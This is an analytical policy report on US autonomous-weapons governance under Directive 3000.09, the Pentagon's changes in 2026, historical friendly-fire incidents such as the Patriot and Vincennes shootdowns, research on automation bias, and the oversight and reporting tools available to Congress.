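The figure of zero is hard to interpret. The military may not have tried to develop any autonomous weapon outside the exemptions, or the services may have designed or labeled their weapons to stay within them. The wording also doesn't rule out waivers, since a weapon with a waiver wouldn't have been "required" to undergo review.

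After the 2023 update, the Pentagon stopped giving even that much information. At a briefing that January, an official told civil society groups that he could not comment on individual weapons. In August 2023, a senior official working on autonomy told DefenseScoop, "we have started that process," but said the details were "not unclassified". This suggests that officials had begun to apply the new procedure, but it does not show that they had finished a review or approved anything. The next month, a spokesperson declined to comment and, when asked again, gave no explicit reason.

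The Pentagon has not published the number of weapons that officials have reviewed, approved, rejected or exempted by waiver since 2019, although recent laws require reports to Congress on approvals and waivers. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* still described the department as "largely unforthcoming". Secrecy is harder to justify for yearly totals, which would probably reveal little to an enemy, than for details of a particular weapon, which an enemy could use to defeat it.

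### The changes of 2026

The Pentagon made its first change on January 9, when it ordered a new contract policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to Arms Control Today. The order also implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

The January order did not change Directive 3000.09, but it could stop vendors from keeping their AI models out of weapons the Pentagon has approved. If the launcher-hunting drone used a commercial model, the vendor's terms might previously have forbidden that use even if all the senior officials had approved the drone. Under the new policy, the vendor would have to allow the use if it was lawful, and no statute bans autonomous weapons as a class.

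Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions. On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and bar defense contractors from working with the company. Other vendors now have a strong reason to accept the Pentagon's terms, which makes its internal reviews more important.

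The White House memorandum of June 5, NSPM-11, which ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing and controllable AI. It doesn't mention the senior reviews, the exemptions or the waiver. The Pentagon could therefore argue that almost any rewrite complied, from a light edit to one that removed the senior reviews. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so some of the new policy may be secret.

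A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth to question whether 90 days was long enough to analyze the risks to US troops. He argued, among other things, that an enemy might deliberately cause an accident. For example, it might trick a hastily fielded drone into killing civilians in a country that hosts US bases, hoping the country would expel the Americans. Gallego asked for answers by June 26. About a week after sending the letter, he told NOTUS that he had not heard back.

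Horowitz, who led the 2023 update, told NOTUS that he was less worried because he trusted the military to prioritize reliability. He is probably right that commanders don't want weapons that miss or hit their own side. That incentive gives less protection to the driver of a delivery truck that is mistakenly hit, because from a distance the strike may look like a success.

A Defense Department official also told NOTUS that, according to the directive, operators have "always been in the loop" when they use autonomous capabilities. The 2023 text does not require this, so the official may have been using the phrase loosely.

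No revised directive had become public by early December, three months after the September 3 deadline. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued a new version without publishing it. The defense committees should learn of any change before the public does, because the law requires the Pentagon to notify them within 30 days.

Hegseth has also put pressure on reviewers in a related area, weapons that stop drones. His September 28 memo requires officials who review or approve counter-drone requests to treat delays as operational risks, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). A corrected version of November 5 tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*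 (Vincent, 2026). The correction also deleted a line about coordinating a fielding review with a deputy general counsel. This may just be tidying up, since the correction's stated purpose was to remove references to that post.

Many counter-drone weapons are probably exempt from senior review because they defend bases against equipment and an operator supervises them. Their main safeguards are therefore the ordinary safety and legal reviews, which the memos are meant to speed up. Delay can be dangerous when drones are flying over a base. But an official who takes three extra weeks to find out whether a gun can mistake a medical helicopter for a drone now has to report the delay as a risk, and the memos don't seem to require a similar report from an official who approves the gun too quickly.

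The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would also cut funding for DOT&E, its independent tester, by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Today. If Congress approved the cut, the services would still have to test their weapons, but DOT&E would presumably examine fewer test plans and order fewer retests. The cut would come as software updates require more frequent retests.

The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want Congress to give it acquisition authority. If Congress doesn't act, according to the memo, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The 2023 directive makes the military departments, Special Operations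 Command and the defense agencies responsible for testing weapons, arranging legal reviews and requesting senior approval. A new command that bought its own weapons wouldn't be on that list, so the rewrite would have to add it or leave those duties unassigned.

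## US weapons in service and their record

The Pentagon does not publish a list of its weapons sorted by class, so an investigator would have to compile one. Most of the older weapons are well known.

The list below starts with the air defenses, followed by newer weapons. Each weapon's class is the most likely one given public descriptions, and an investigator with access to the manuals might change several.

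| Weapon | What the machine does | What the person does | Likely class | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships | Finds incoming missiles, tracks them and fires | Switches on automatic mode, watches, can stop it | Operator-supervised in automatic mode | How often crews use automatic mode |
| Land-based Phalanx, which protects bases | Detects rockets and mortar shells, aims and fires | Checks for friendly aircraft and normally authorizes firing | Semi-autonomous or operator-supervised, depending on mode | Which mode each base uses |
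| Aegis, the combat system on cruisers and destroyers | Tracks many objects at once; can fire missiles under preset rules | Sets the rules and the mode; authorizes or stops shots | Semi-autonomous or operator-supervised, depending on mode | The preset rules |
| Patriot, the Army's mobile missile defense | Classifies objects; can fire automatically | Authorizes each shot or stops it, depending on mode | Semi-autonomous or operator-supervised, depending on mode | Current rates of false classification |
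| LRASM, a long-range anti-ship missile | Steers around defenses and recognizes its target among other ships | Selects the target before launch | Semi-autonomous if the selection is specific enough | What it does if the chosen ship has gone |
| CAPTOR, a mine containing a torpedo (retired) | Listens for a submarine and releases the torpedo | Chooses where to lay it | Functionally autonomous, but the directive excludes mines | How well its planned successor tells submarines apart |
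| Loitering munitions, such as the Switchblade 600 | Follow a target and steer into it | Selects the target | Usually semi-autonomous | Which have an unused autonomous mode |
| Drone boats | Navigate, avoid collisions and travel in groups | Sets the mission; selects targets if the boat is armed | Outside the directive if unarmed, otherwise probably semi-autonomous | Which are armed, and how they find targets |
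| Drone wingmen for fighters (in development) | Fly themselves and carry sensors or missiles | Gives them tasks and authorizes attacks | Semi-autonomous, as planned | What they may do after losing contact |
| Counter-drone guns | Detect drones, track them and aim | Approves the shot or pulls the trigger | Semi-autonomous or operator-supervised | Which can fire without approval |

Four of these weapons fall into different classes depending on their mode, so an investigator would also need to know which modes crews used, where, and for how long.

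The CAPTOR mine could wait on the seabed for months and then attack a submarine that nobody had selected, which made it more independent than most of the other weapons in the table. The Navy has retired it but has been developing a similar weapon called Hammerhead. Neither needs senior review because both are mines, even though a drone submarine that lay in the same place and fired the same torpedo presumably would need it.

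### How fast fielding is growing

In August 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and boats within 18 to 24 months to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The Pentagon set aside about $500 million for it in fiscal year 2024 and asked for a similar amount for 2025. Its purchases included Switchblade 600s, and in September 2024 it added a second phase for counter-drone defenses. By the deadline of August 2025, it had reportedly delivered hundreds of drones rather than thousands.

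A new organization, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, then took over the work. Its budget was about $225 million in fiscal year 2026. For 2027, the Pentagon requested about $54 billion, more than 200 times as much. Congress would have to approve most of that money in a separate budget bill, so the request shows what the Pentagon wants more reliably than what it will buy.

These figures also make the growth in autonomous weapons look larger than it is. "Autonomous" in a program's title often means only that a drone can fly itself to a destination. Many of the drones are unarmed, and people steer many of the armed ones by hand.

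In July 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to create a single manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On September 30, he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, with "service-like authorities" and a four-star commander (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command needs legislation, and an interim team called Project Agincourt is preparing for it. Owen West, who had been running the Defense Innovation Unit, leads the team with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief.

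A November 30 memo that Vincent obtained requires the team to discuss the command's proposed powers with Congress by December 31. The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by January 7, 2027. Congress has a good opportunity to attach conditions because the Pentagon is asking for something.

Hegseth wants the command to link troops directly with companies so that they can keep adapting weapons during a war. An inventory of those weapons would quickly go out of date. Each drone's entry would need a software version and a date, and investigators would have to check whether last month's entry still described the same weapon.

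### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The newer weapons have little public record so far, but Patriot has a long one, including two detailed cases from the 2003 invasion of Iraq in which it shot down friendly aircraft.

In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires only if an operator authorizes the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode's firing logic to Safeguard, a 1970s defense against nuclear missiles. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, learned this from one of the system's engineers. Safeguard would have fought at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when accidentally hitting a friendly aircraft would have been a minor concern, whereas Patriot operates in lower, more crowded airspace.

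The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too quickly for a person to handle every step, and the Army changed its practice after the war. Hawley warned in a 1992 paper that the Army was heading for trouble.

Early on March 23, 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew signaled the aircraft to identify itself and got no reply. The battery fired, killing both airmen.

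The British inquiry, which the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes, found a long list of contributory causes:

- The computer's criteria for recognizing an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, instead of the ones Iraq was known to have. They were so broad that an ordinary descent matched them.
- The Tornado's identification system had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit didn't display.
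- The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had only a radio relay through a neighboring battery, so it couldn't see the wider air picture.
- The Army had trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. They had little practice at spotting false alarms.

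The inquiry also blamed the battery's "autonomous" operation, by which it meant that the battery was cut off from headquarters, not that the machine fired by itself. According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile, while Hawley's account implies that the battery was in automatic mode. US Central Command concluded that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

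The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the British investigators. An April 2026 paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, gives a figure of less than ten seconds, but the investigators' figure is more credible because they had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder. The longer time also makes the case more worrying, because a minute is long enough to ask a question over the radio. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

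**The F/A-18.** After that accident, commanders wanted another check before any shot. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so they could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On April 2, according to Hawley, radar interference created a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. An officer at the battalion's command post, meaning only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so once the launchers were ready, the first available one fired. The interceptor used its own seeker to look for a missile, found none, and hit a Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

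Central Command's summary gave a different account, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In that account, two batteries and a command center each mistook the jet for a missile, each report made the others "increasingly confident", and the command center ordered two missiles launched. The two accounts are compatible if Central Command counted the order to ready the launchers as an order to fire. Otherwise, they disagree about whether anybody decided to shoot.

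An investigator would want to settle which version is right, because they have different remedies. In Hawley's version, the controls were dangerous because an officer gave an order that sounded cautious but allowed the machine to fire. In Central Command's version, the checks weren't independent enough. If the same interference caused the error at both batteries, the second report shouldn't have made anyone more confident in the first.

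The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, examined the whole campaign and considered Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The board counted eight of these engagements as successes and one as a probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused any damage or deaths among coalition forces.

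The board found three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents. The military's electronic identification system "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Air defense systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software. That design suited a heavy missile attack, but coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, more than 4,000 for each ballistic missile.

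Like the launcher-hunting drone among delivery trucks, Patriot had a low error rate, but a large share of its targets were still mistakes. It shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But it engaged only nine real missiles, so two of its eleven targets, or 18%, were friendly aircraft.

The board recommended more operator involvement and control, which would require changes to software, displays and training. According to Hawley, the Army added oversight of firing decisions and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications, but didn't substantially lengthen the training. Hawley believes an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice, regardless of the supervision described in the manual.

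After the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. This protected pilots, but a ballistic missile might have landed before permission arrived. No more ballistic missiles came during the invasion, so the rule was never tested against one.

### The USS Vincennes

People can also misread a weapon system that is working correctly. On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system had tracked the airliner as it climbed, but crew members told the captain that it was a fighter diving toward them.

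The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) used data tapes from the Vincennes to reconstruct what happened. The ship was fighting small Iranian boats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. Early on, an operator picked up an identification code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. It probably came from another aircraft on the ground, because the operator's equipment kept receiving signals from the area around the airfield unless somebody changed its range setting by hand. From then on, nearly everyone in the air-defense team treated the airliner as an F-14.

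The airliner didn't answer the ship's warnings. As it got closer, the petty officer responsible for the tactical picture repeatedly reported that it was losing altitude and gaining speed. The petty officer's own readout would have shown it climbing. A more senior officer passed the reports to the captain without looking at the readout directly in front of him, which also showed the airliner climbing. The senior officer later explained that he trusted the people he worked with and "had no reason to doubt them". When the captain gave the order to fire, the airliner was above 13,000 feet.

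About seven minutes passed between the first detection and that decision. The captain learned of the possible threat about four minutes before deciding and had less than a minute to make the final choice. A medical team suggested that the petty officer had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which people who firmly expect something reject evidence that doesn't fit.

The two senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the misreading mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it unlikely that this report alone decided the issue, since the aircraft had stayed silent and was still approaching during a battle. Both concluded that the captain had acted reasonably given what he knew.

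Under the Pentagon's current definitions, this was a semi-autonomous engagement, because a person selected the target and ordered the shot. A human was in the loop throughout, and 290 people still died. An automatic system might not have spared them either. Aegis measured the altitude correctly but couldn't identify the type of aircraft, so a system set to treat silent, approaching aircraft as hostile might also have fired.

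The display also contributed to the Vincennes shootdown. The captain's large screens didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so he relied on what people told him. The chairman recommended displaying this and separating vital information from the rest. A better display might have prevented the shootdown, so the incident is a poor example of pure human error.

### The school in Minab

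On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, a strike destroyed a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reported deaths range from about 150 to at least 175, most of them children. This is the 2026 case that has attracted the most attention, but it is harder to use as evidence because the Pentagon hasn't released its findings.

A preliminary US military inquiry found that the United States was responsible, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). A Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said the cause was probably an intelligence error. The school was on the same block as buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which were a lawful target, as Just Security explains.

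Less is established about AI's role in the Minab strike. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials have said the military used the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets in the campaign and help choose weapons for them. That confirms AI's role in the campaign, but not in this strike. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg has reported that Maven recommended the school site. The Pentagon hasn't confirmed this publicly or explained what anyone checked before approving the target.

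Other reports suggest that old data was a large part of the problem. An analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but the strike's planners missed the note, according to a Los Angeles Times report described in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. CNN's sources said that officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If these reports are right, a planner working without AI could have made the same mistake from the same database. AI might still have made the mistake more likely by producing targets faster than people could recheck them, but the inquiry would have to show this, and it has not been published.

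The missiles were reportedly Tomahawks, which normally fly to a location that planners have programmed. A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore probably not have covered this strike, but a rule about the evidence people must see before they approve a target might have.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it's wrong or to overlook problems the machine hasn't flagged. It may have contributed to the Tornado case, and it worries critics of targeting software. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, the AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn testified that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Accident investigations can't show how common the bias is, because they mostly cover cases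 that went wrong. Experiments can at least compare people who get machine advice with people who don't, or measure how often bad advice changes people's minds.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports two experiments with 558 people in total. Participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember which was which and decide whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. After their first answer, a robot gave its opinion, which was in fact random, and they could change their minds. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answers in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

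This is a striking result, but the task made people unusually easy to sway because they had only a brief memory to rely on and couldn't recheck anything. The participants were students and online volunteers who hadn't trained for the task or learned from experience how often the robot was wrong. A targeting officer with the time and means to open a fresh satellite image might do much better.

Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn used a much larger sample in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect leveled off among people who knew the most. A short course that taught operators what the software can do, but not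 how it fails, could therefore be worse than none. But the experiment compared people who already differed in knowledge, so it doesn't directly show what training would do.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an older experiment in which people could check a computer against instruments that were always correct. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft with these instruments, and half of them also had a computer that alerted them to important events. When the computer missed an event, the students using it noticed the event only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no computer. When it gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about 65% of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it.

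That is probably the best evidence that putting accurate information on the screen isn't enough. It resembles the Vincennes case, except that there the officers trusted each other instead of a computer. Still, the students encountered the computer's failures in situations designed for the study. If a computer makes very few mistakes, people using it could do worse when it is wrong but better overall.

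Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. It relies partly on a laboratory study of drivers using automated cars. A road is easier to understand than a radar picture, so weapon operators may need longer. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute to decide and still got it wrong. Extra time helps only if operators have useful information to check and feel free to distrust the machine.

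### Successful defenses

Most of the cases above are failures, but a fair record also has to include the times the same weapons saved people or avoided pointless shots. In 2003, Patriot engaged nine Iraqi missiles and left another six alone because they were heading for places that didn't need defending, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

From October 2023, Houthi forces in Yemen fired large numbers of drones and missiles at merchant ships and US warships in the Red Sea. Aegis destroyers shot down many of them, and in January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to destroy a cruise missile that had come within about a mile of the ship. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, mistook a returning US F/A-18 for an enemy missile, much the same confusion as in 2003 despite two decades of improvements in software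 and training. The cruiser shot down the aircraft, but both aviators ejected and survived.

Public accounts rarely give the firing mode for each shot, so we can't tell how many of these successes depended on automatic firing. In some cases, the weapon clearly had to fire within seconds. In others, an operator with a good display might have had time to approve each shot and achieve the same result.

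Failing to fire can also be deadly. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors while the ship's Phalanx was on standby. The Navy then gave captains clearer authority to defend their ships without waiting for an attack, and the captain of the Vincennes was operating under those rules a year later. A rule that reduces failures to fire can make mistaken firings more likely, and vice versa, so Congress would need figures for both before changing the rules for ship defenses.

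The record is a fairly good argument for keeping supervised defenses against missiles, with better identification and more skeptical crews. Missiles are fast, often come from a known direction and rarely resemble anything civilian except aircraft, and the worst mistakes have involved aircraft. It is a much weaker argument for weapons that search roads or towns, where almost everything in view may be civilian.

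Engineers wrote the software rules for older systems line by line and could usually trace an error afterward. Newer image-recognition software learns from examples, so its mistakes are harder to predict. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, when the US military used Maven to monitor refugee movements in Ukraine in 2022, the system was not much use at first because it had learned mainly from images of the Middle East and Afghanistan. It became useful only after the military collected new satellite images of Ukraine and added them to its training data.

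## What Congress can find out

The Pentagon has much of the information missing from the public record, such as which firing modes crews use, which weapons have been through senior review and what went wrong at Minab. Congress can ask for the information, demand it, send auditors to look for it, or hold up something the Pentagon wants until the Pentagon provides it. The minority party can use only some of these methods.

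### Letters, briefings and hearings

Any member of Congress can write to the secretary of defense, but the secretary doesn't have to answer. The Justice Department advised in 2017 that individual members have no authority to conduct oversight unless their chamber or a committee has delegated it, so agencies can treat replying to most of their letters as voluntary. A letter from a committee chair usually gets more attention because the chair may be able to follow it with a subpoena.

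Briefings are quicker than hearings and can cover classified material. But the Pentagon usually chooses the briefer, and often nobody keeps a transcript, so members may later disagree about what officials told them. Since October 2025, most Pentagon staff have also needed approval from the department's legislative affairs office before dealing with Congress, which makes it harder for a committee to call a drone's test engineer and ask about its last trial.

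At an open hearing, officials answer on the record and can face prosecution for lying. They can put off a hard question by offering to answer it in a closed session, where members may hear the answer but can't repeat it. Members typically get about five minutes each, which is enough time to ask how many weapons have passed senior review but not to go through a test report.

### Subpoenas and contempt

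A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Committees can issue one by majority vote, and many House committees let the chair do it alone. The minority can propose a subpoena but will lose the vote if the majority is united. House subpoenas expire when a Congress ends, so one issued in December 2026 would lapse in early January.

If an official defies a subpoena, the chamber can vote to hold the official in contempt, a crime that carries up to a year in prison. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it doesn't charge officials who withhold information because the president has claimed executive privilege. In 2024 the House held Attorney General Merrick Garland in contempt, and the department declined to charge him. The House can sue instead, but that can take years, during which a drone might go through dozens of software updates. The House subpoenaed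 Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and didn't get his testimony until June 2021.

Executive privilege is the president's claim to keep some communications within the executive branch confidential. It is strongest for advice to the president and weakest for facts. A committee would probably struggle to get the discussions behind the White House memorandum of June 2026. It would have a much better claim to a drone's error rate in testing, because the error rate is a fact and Congress paid for the drone.

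Companies are easier to compel than officials because they can't normally claim executive privilege, and the Justice Department is more willing to prosecute people outside government. A company can't legally refuse a congressional subpoena on the ground that its software is a trade secret, but in practice committees often negotiate, for example by sending staff to read the code at the company's office without taking copies. Getting the software is harder if the Pentagon never bought the right to inspect it, because the Pentagon then can't hand it over and a committee has to deal with the manufacturer directly.

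### Auditors and inspectors

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. A law or a committee's report on a bill can require an audit, and a committee's chair or senior minority member can request one. GAO is therefore probably the minority's best tool. Its auditors have security clearances and a legal right to most Pentagon records, although GAO rarely goes to court to enforce that right.

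GAO audits can take years, and classification can delay publication further. A House report on the defense bill for fiscal year 2022 asked GAO to review the Navy's uncrewed boats and submarines. GAO delivered a classified report in March 2025 and released a public summary, without the classified findings, in June 2026. By then, the Pentagon had greatly expanded its plans for drones.

The Pentagon's inspector general works inside the department and can audit programs and investigate misconduct. The secretary of defense can stop an inquiry on national security grounds but must explain the reasons to Congress. The president can also dismiss the inspector general, as President Trump did in January 2025. The office can still produce uncomfortable findings. In 2025 the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked it to examine Secretary Hegseth's use of the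 messaging app Signal to discuss strikes in Yemen. It reported about eight months later, although Hegseth had declined an interview.

Congress also relies on the Pentagon's weapons tester, DOT&E, for independent test results. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that in May 2025 the defense secretary told the office to cut its civilian staff and end any function that the law didn't require or that duplicated other work. A committee can demand every test report DOT&E has, but if the cuts mean fewer tests are run, there will be fewer results to demand.

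### Holding up nominations and money

One senator can slow down nominations. The Senate usually approves military promotions in large batches without a vote, which works only if nobody objects. In 2023 Senator Tommy Tuberville, an Alabama Republican, objected to more than 400 promotions over the Pentagon's policy of paying for troops to travel for abortions. His holds mainly hurt officers who had no say in the policy. He gave up most of them after about ten months, and the policy stayed in place.

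A hold on the first head of the Autonomous Warfare Command would be more targeted. A four-star commander needs Senate confirmation, and senators could refuse to consent to a quick vote until the Pentagon delivered specific documents. Before the vote, they could also ask the nominee in writing to commit to providing information about waivers and accidents. But the majority can overcome one senator's hold by taking the time for a separate vote.

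Congress can also withhold money for something officials care about. The defense law for fiscal year 2026 withheld a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over unedited video of its strikes on suspected drug boats. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) found more travel restrictions in the Senate's bill for 2027, along with "plenty of reporting requirements". Travel restrictions are useful partly because they are fairly mild. Congress might hesitate to stop paying for missile defense because a report was late, but it can withhold an official's travel money without putting any troops at risk.

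### Classified information

Members of Congress don't need security clearances, but their staff do, and few members have time to read a test report themselves. The Pentagon also puts some weapons in special access programs, which have tighter limits on who may know about them. For the most sensitive of these, it can restrict its reports to the chair and senior minority member of each of the four defense committees. Only eight members of Congress and almost none of their staff could then know about an autonomous weapon.

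Members of Congress who have no technical staff with security clearances can ask good questions, but they would have trouble checking the answers. If officials told them that a weapon misidentified only one vehicle in 500, they would need an expert to check how many vehicles the testers had used, how much those vehicles resembled the target, and whether the software had changed since the test. Giving security clearances to two or three technical staff members might help them more than another briefing.

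### What the Pentagon must already report

Three recent laws require the Pentagon to tell the defense committees about autonomous weapons.

Section 251 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2024 requires the secretary to notify the committees within 30 days of a change to Directive 3000.09, describe the change and explain the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service. The notice can come after the change, so the committees may not get to comment on a draft.

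Section 1066 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2025 requires a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* gives December 31, 2025 as the deadline for the first report, and the requirement ends on December 31, 2029. Each report must list the weapons that officials have approved, exempted by waiver, begun to review or declined to approve, with the dates of approvals and waivers. According to AGORA's *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, an entry in a database of AI laws, the first report covers whatever earlier period the secretary of defense considers relevant, so the secretary can decide whether it goes back to 2012.

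Section 1061 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires faster notice of waivers. The secretary must notify the committees within 30 days of any waiver, describe the weapon, give the reasons and say how long the waiver should last. This duty is permanent and continues under "any successor directive". The section also widened the yearly report to cover legal reviews as well as senior ones, so the Pentagon must now list any lethal autonomous weapon it has excused from legal review. The section doesn't clearly require it to hand over the lawyers' opinions.

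Congress would learn a lot from these laws about weapons that go through senior review, but very little about the others. A supervised gun that defends a base is exempt from the review, and so is a drone that the Army calls semi-autonomous because it has switched off the drone's autonomous mode. The Pentagon could submit an accurate report in which all four lists are empty.

The lists also depend on a procedure that the Pentagon can rewrite. If a new directive abolished the senior reviews, no weapon would need a waiver and the secretary would have none to report. Congress would learn about the change under section 251, but would have to pass a new law to get the information back.

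### Have the reports arrived?

By early December 2026, no copy of the first section 1066 report had appeared publicly, nor had any announcement that the committees had received it. The Pentagon may still have met the deadline, and the committees may have had the report for almost a year. The law requires the report to be unclassified, apart from an optional classified annex, but doesn't require anyone to publish it.

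Members of the defense committees could ask their staff whether the report has arrived and have an answer within an afternoon. If it has, the chair could publish the unclassified part, and journalists could request that part from the Pentagon under the Freedom of Information Act. If it hasn't, the Pentagon has been breaking the law since January, and the committees can object to that even if their members disagree about autonomous weapons.

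The same question would help Congress find out about the missing revision of Directive 3000.09. If the Pentagon had issued a new version on the September 3 deadline, the notice to Congress would have been due by October 3. A member who found no notice could ask Hegseth whether the old directive is still in force.

Several proposals would require more reporting to Congress. In *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33*, Representative Omar (2026) proposed adding an assessment of "human command responsibility" to the yearly report. The Pentagon might write only a few reassuring paragraphs, because it would be assessing itself without a fixed test.

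Reports on accidents would probably be more informative. Under current laws, Congress learns which weapons the Pentagon approved but not how they behaved afterward. The Senate's defense bill for 2027 would require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of AI safety testing, according to NOTUS. A separate bill would cover AI companies that work for the Pentagon. According to *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act Section by Section* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, contractors would have 72 hours to report a security breach and seven days to report worrying behavior by a model, and the Pentagon would have another seven days to tell Congress.

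The broadest proposal is the AWARE Act, which Senator Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, introduced in 2024. According to *The Artificial Intelligence Weapons Accountability and Risk Evaluation (AWARE) Act*, from Welch's office, the Pentagon would keep a "risk ledger" of all its AI-enabled weapons and targeting systems, including software that directly supports them. It would assess each one every year for dependability, cybersecurity, bias, tendency to escalate conflicts, effects on privacy and risk to civilians. It would also reassess a system when buying it, starting a weapons review or updating the underlying AI model. The ledger would note which systems foreign governments had received or used. The bill wouldn't ban or restrict anything.

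The ledger would cover software that gives an officer a list of forty targets, which the current reports leave out, and calling a drone semi-autonomous wouldn't exempt it. But the ledger would require a lot of paperwork. If a manufacturer updated a drone's model every week, the Pentagon would have to complete 52 assessments a year for that drone alone, and officials would soon be copying the last one. Congress would probably learn more from a full reassessment after each major change and a short automatic test after every other update.

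### The Patriot at Dhahran

GAO's investigation of a 1991 Patriot missile defense failure illustrates what auditors need. On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery on duty nearby did not fire. Howard Wolpe, the chairman of a House science subcommittee, asked GAO whether the software was to blame, and GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explained the failure within a year of the attack.

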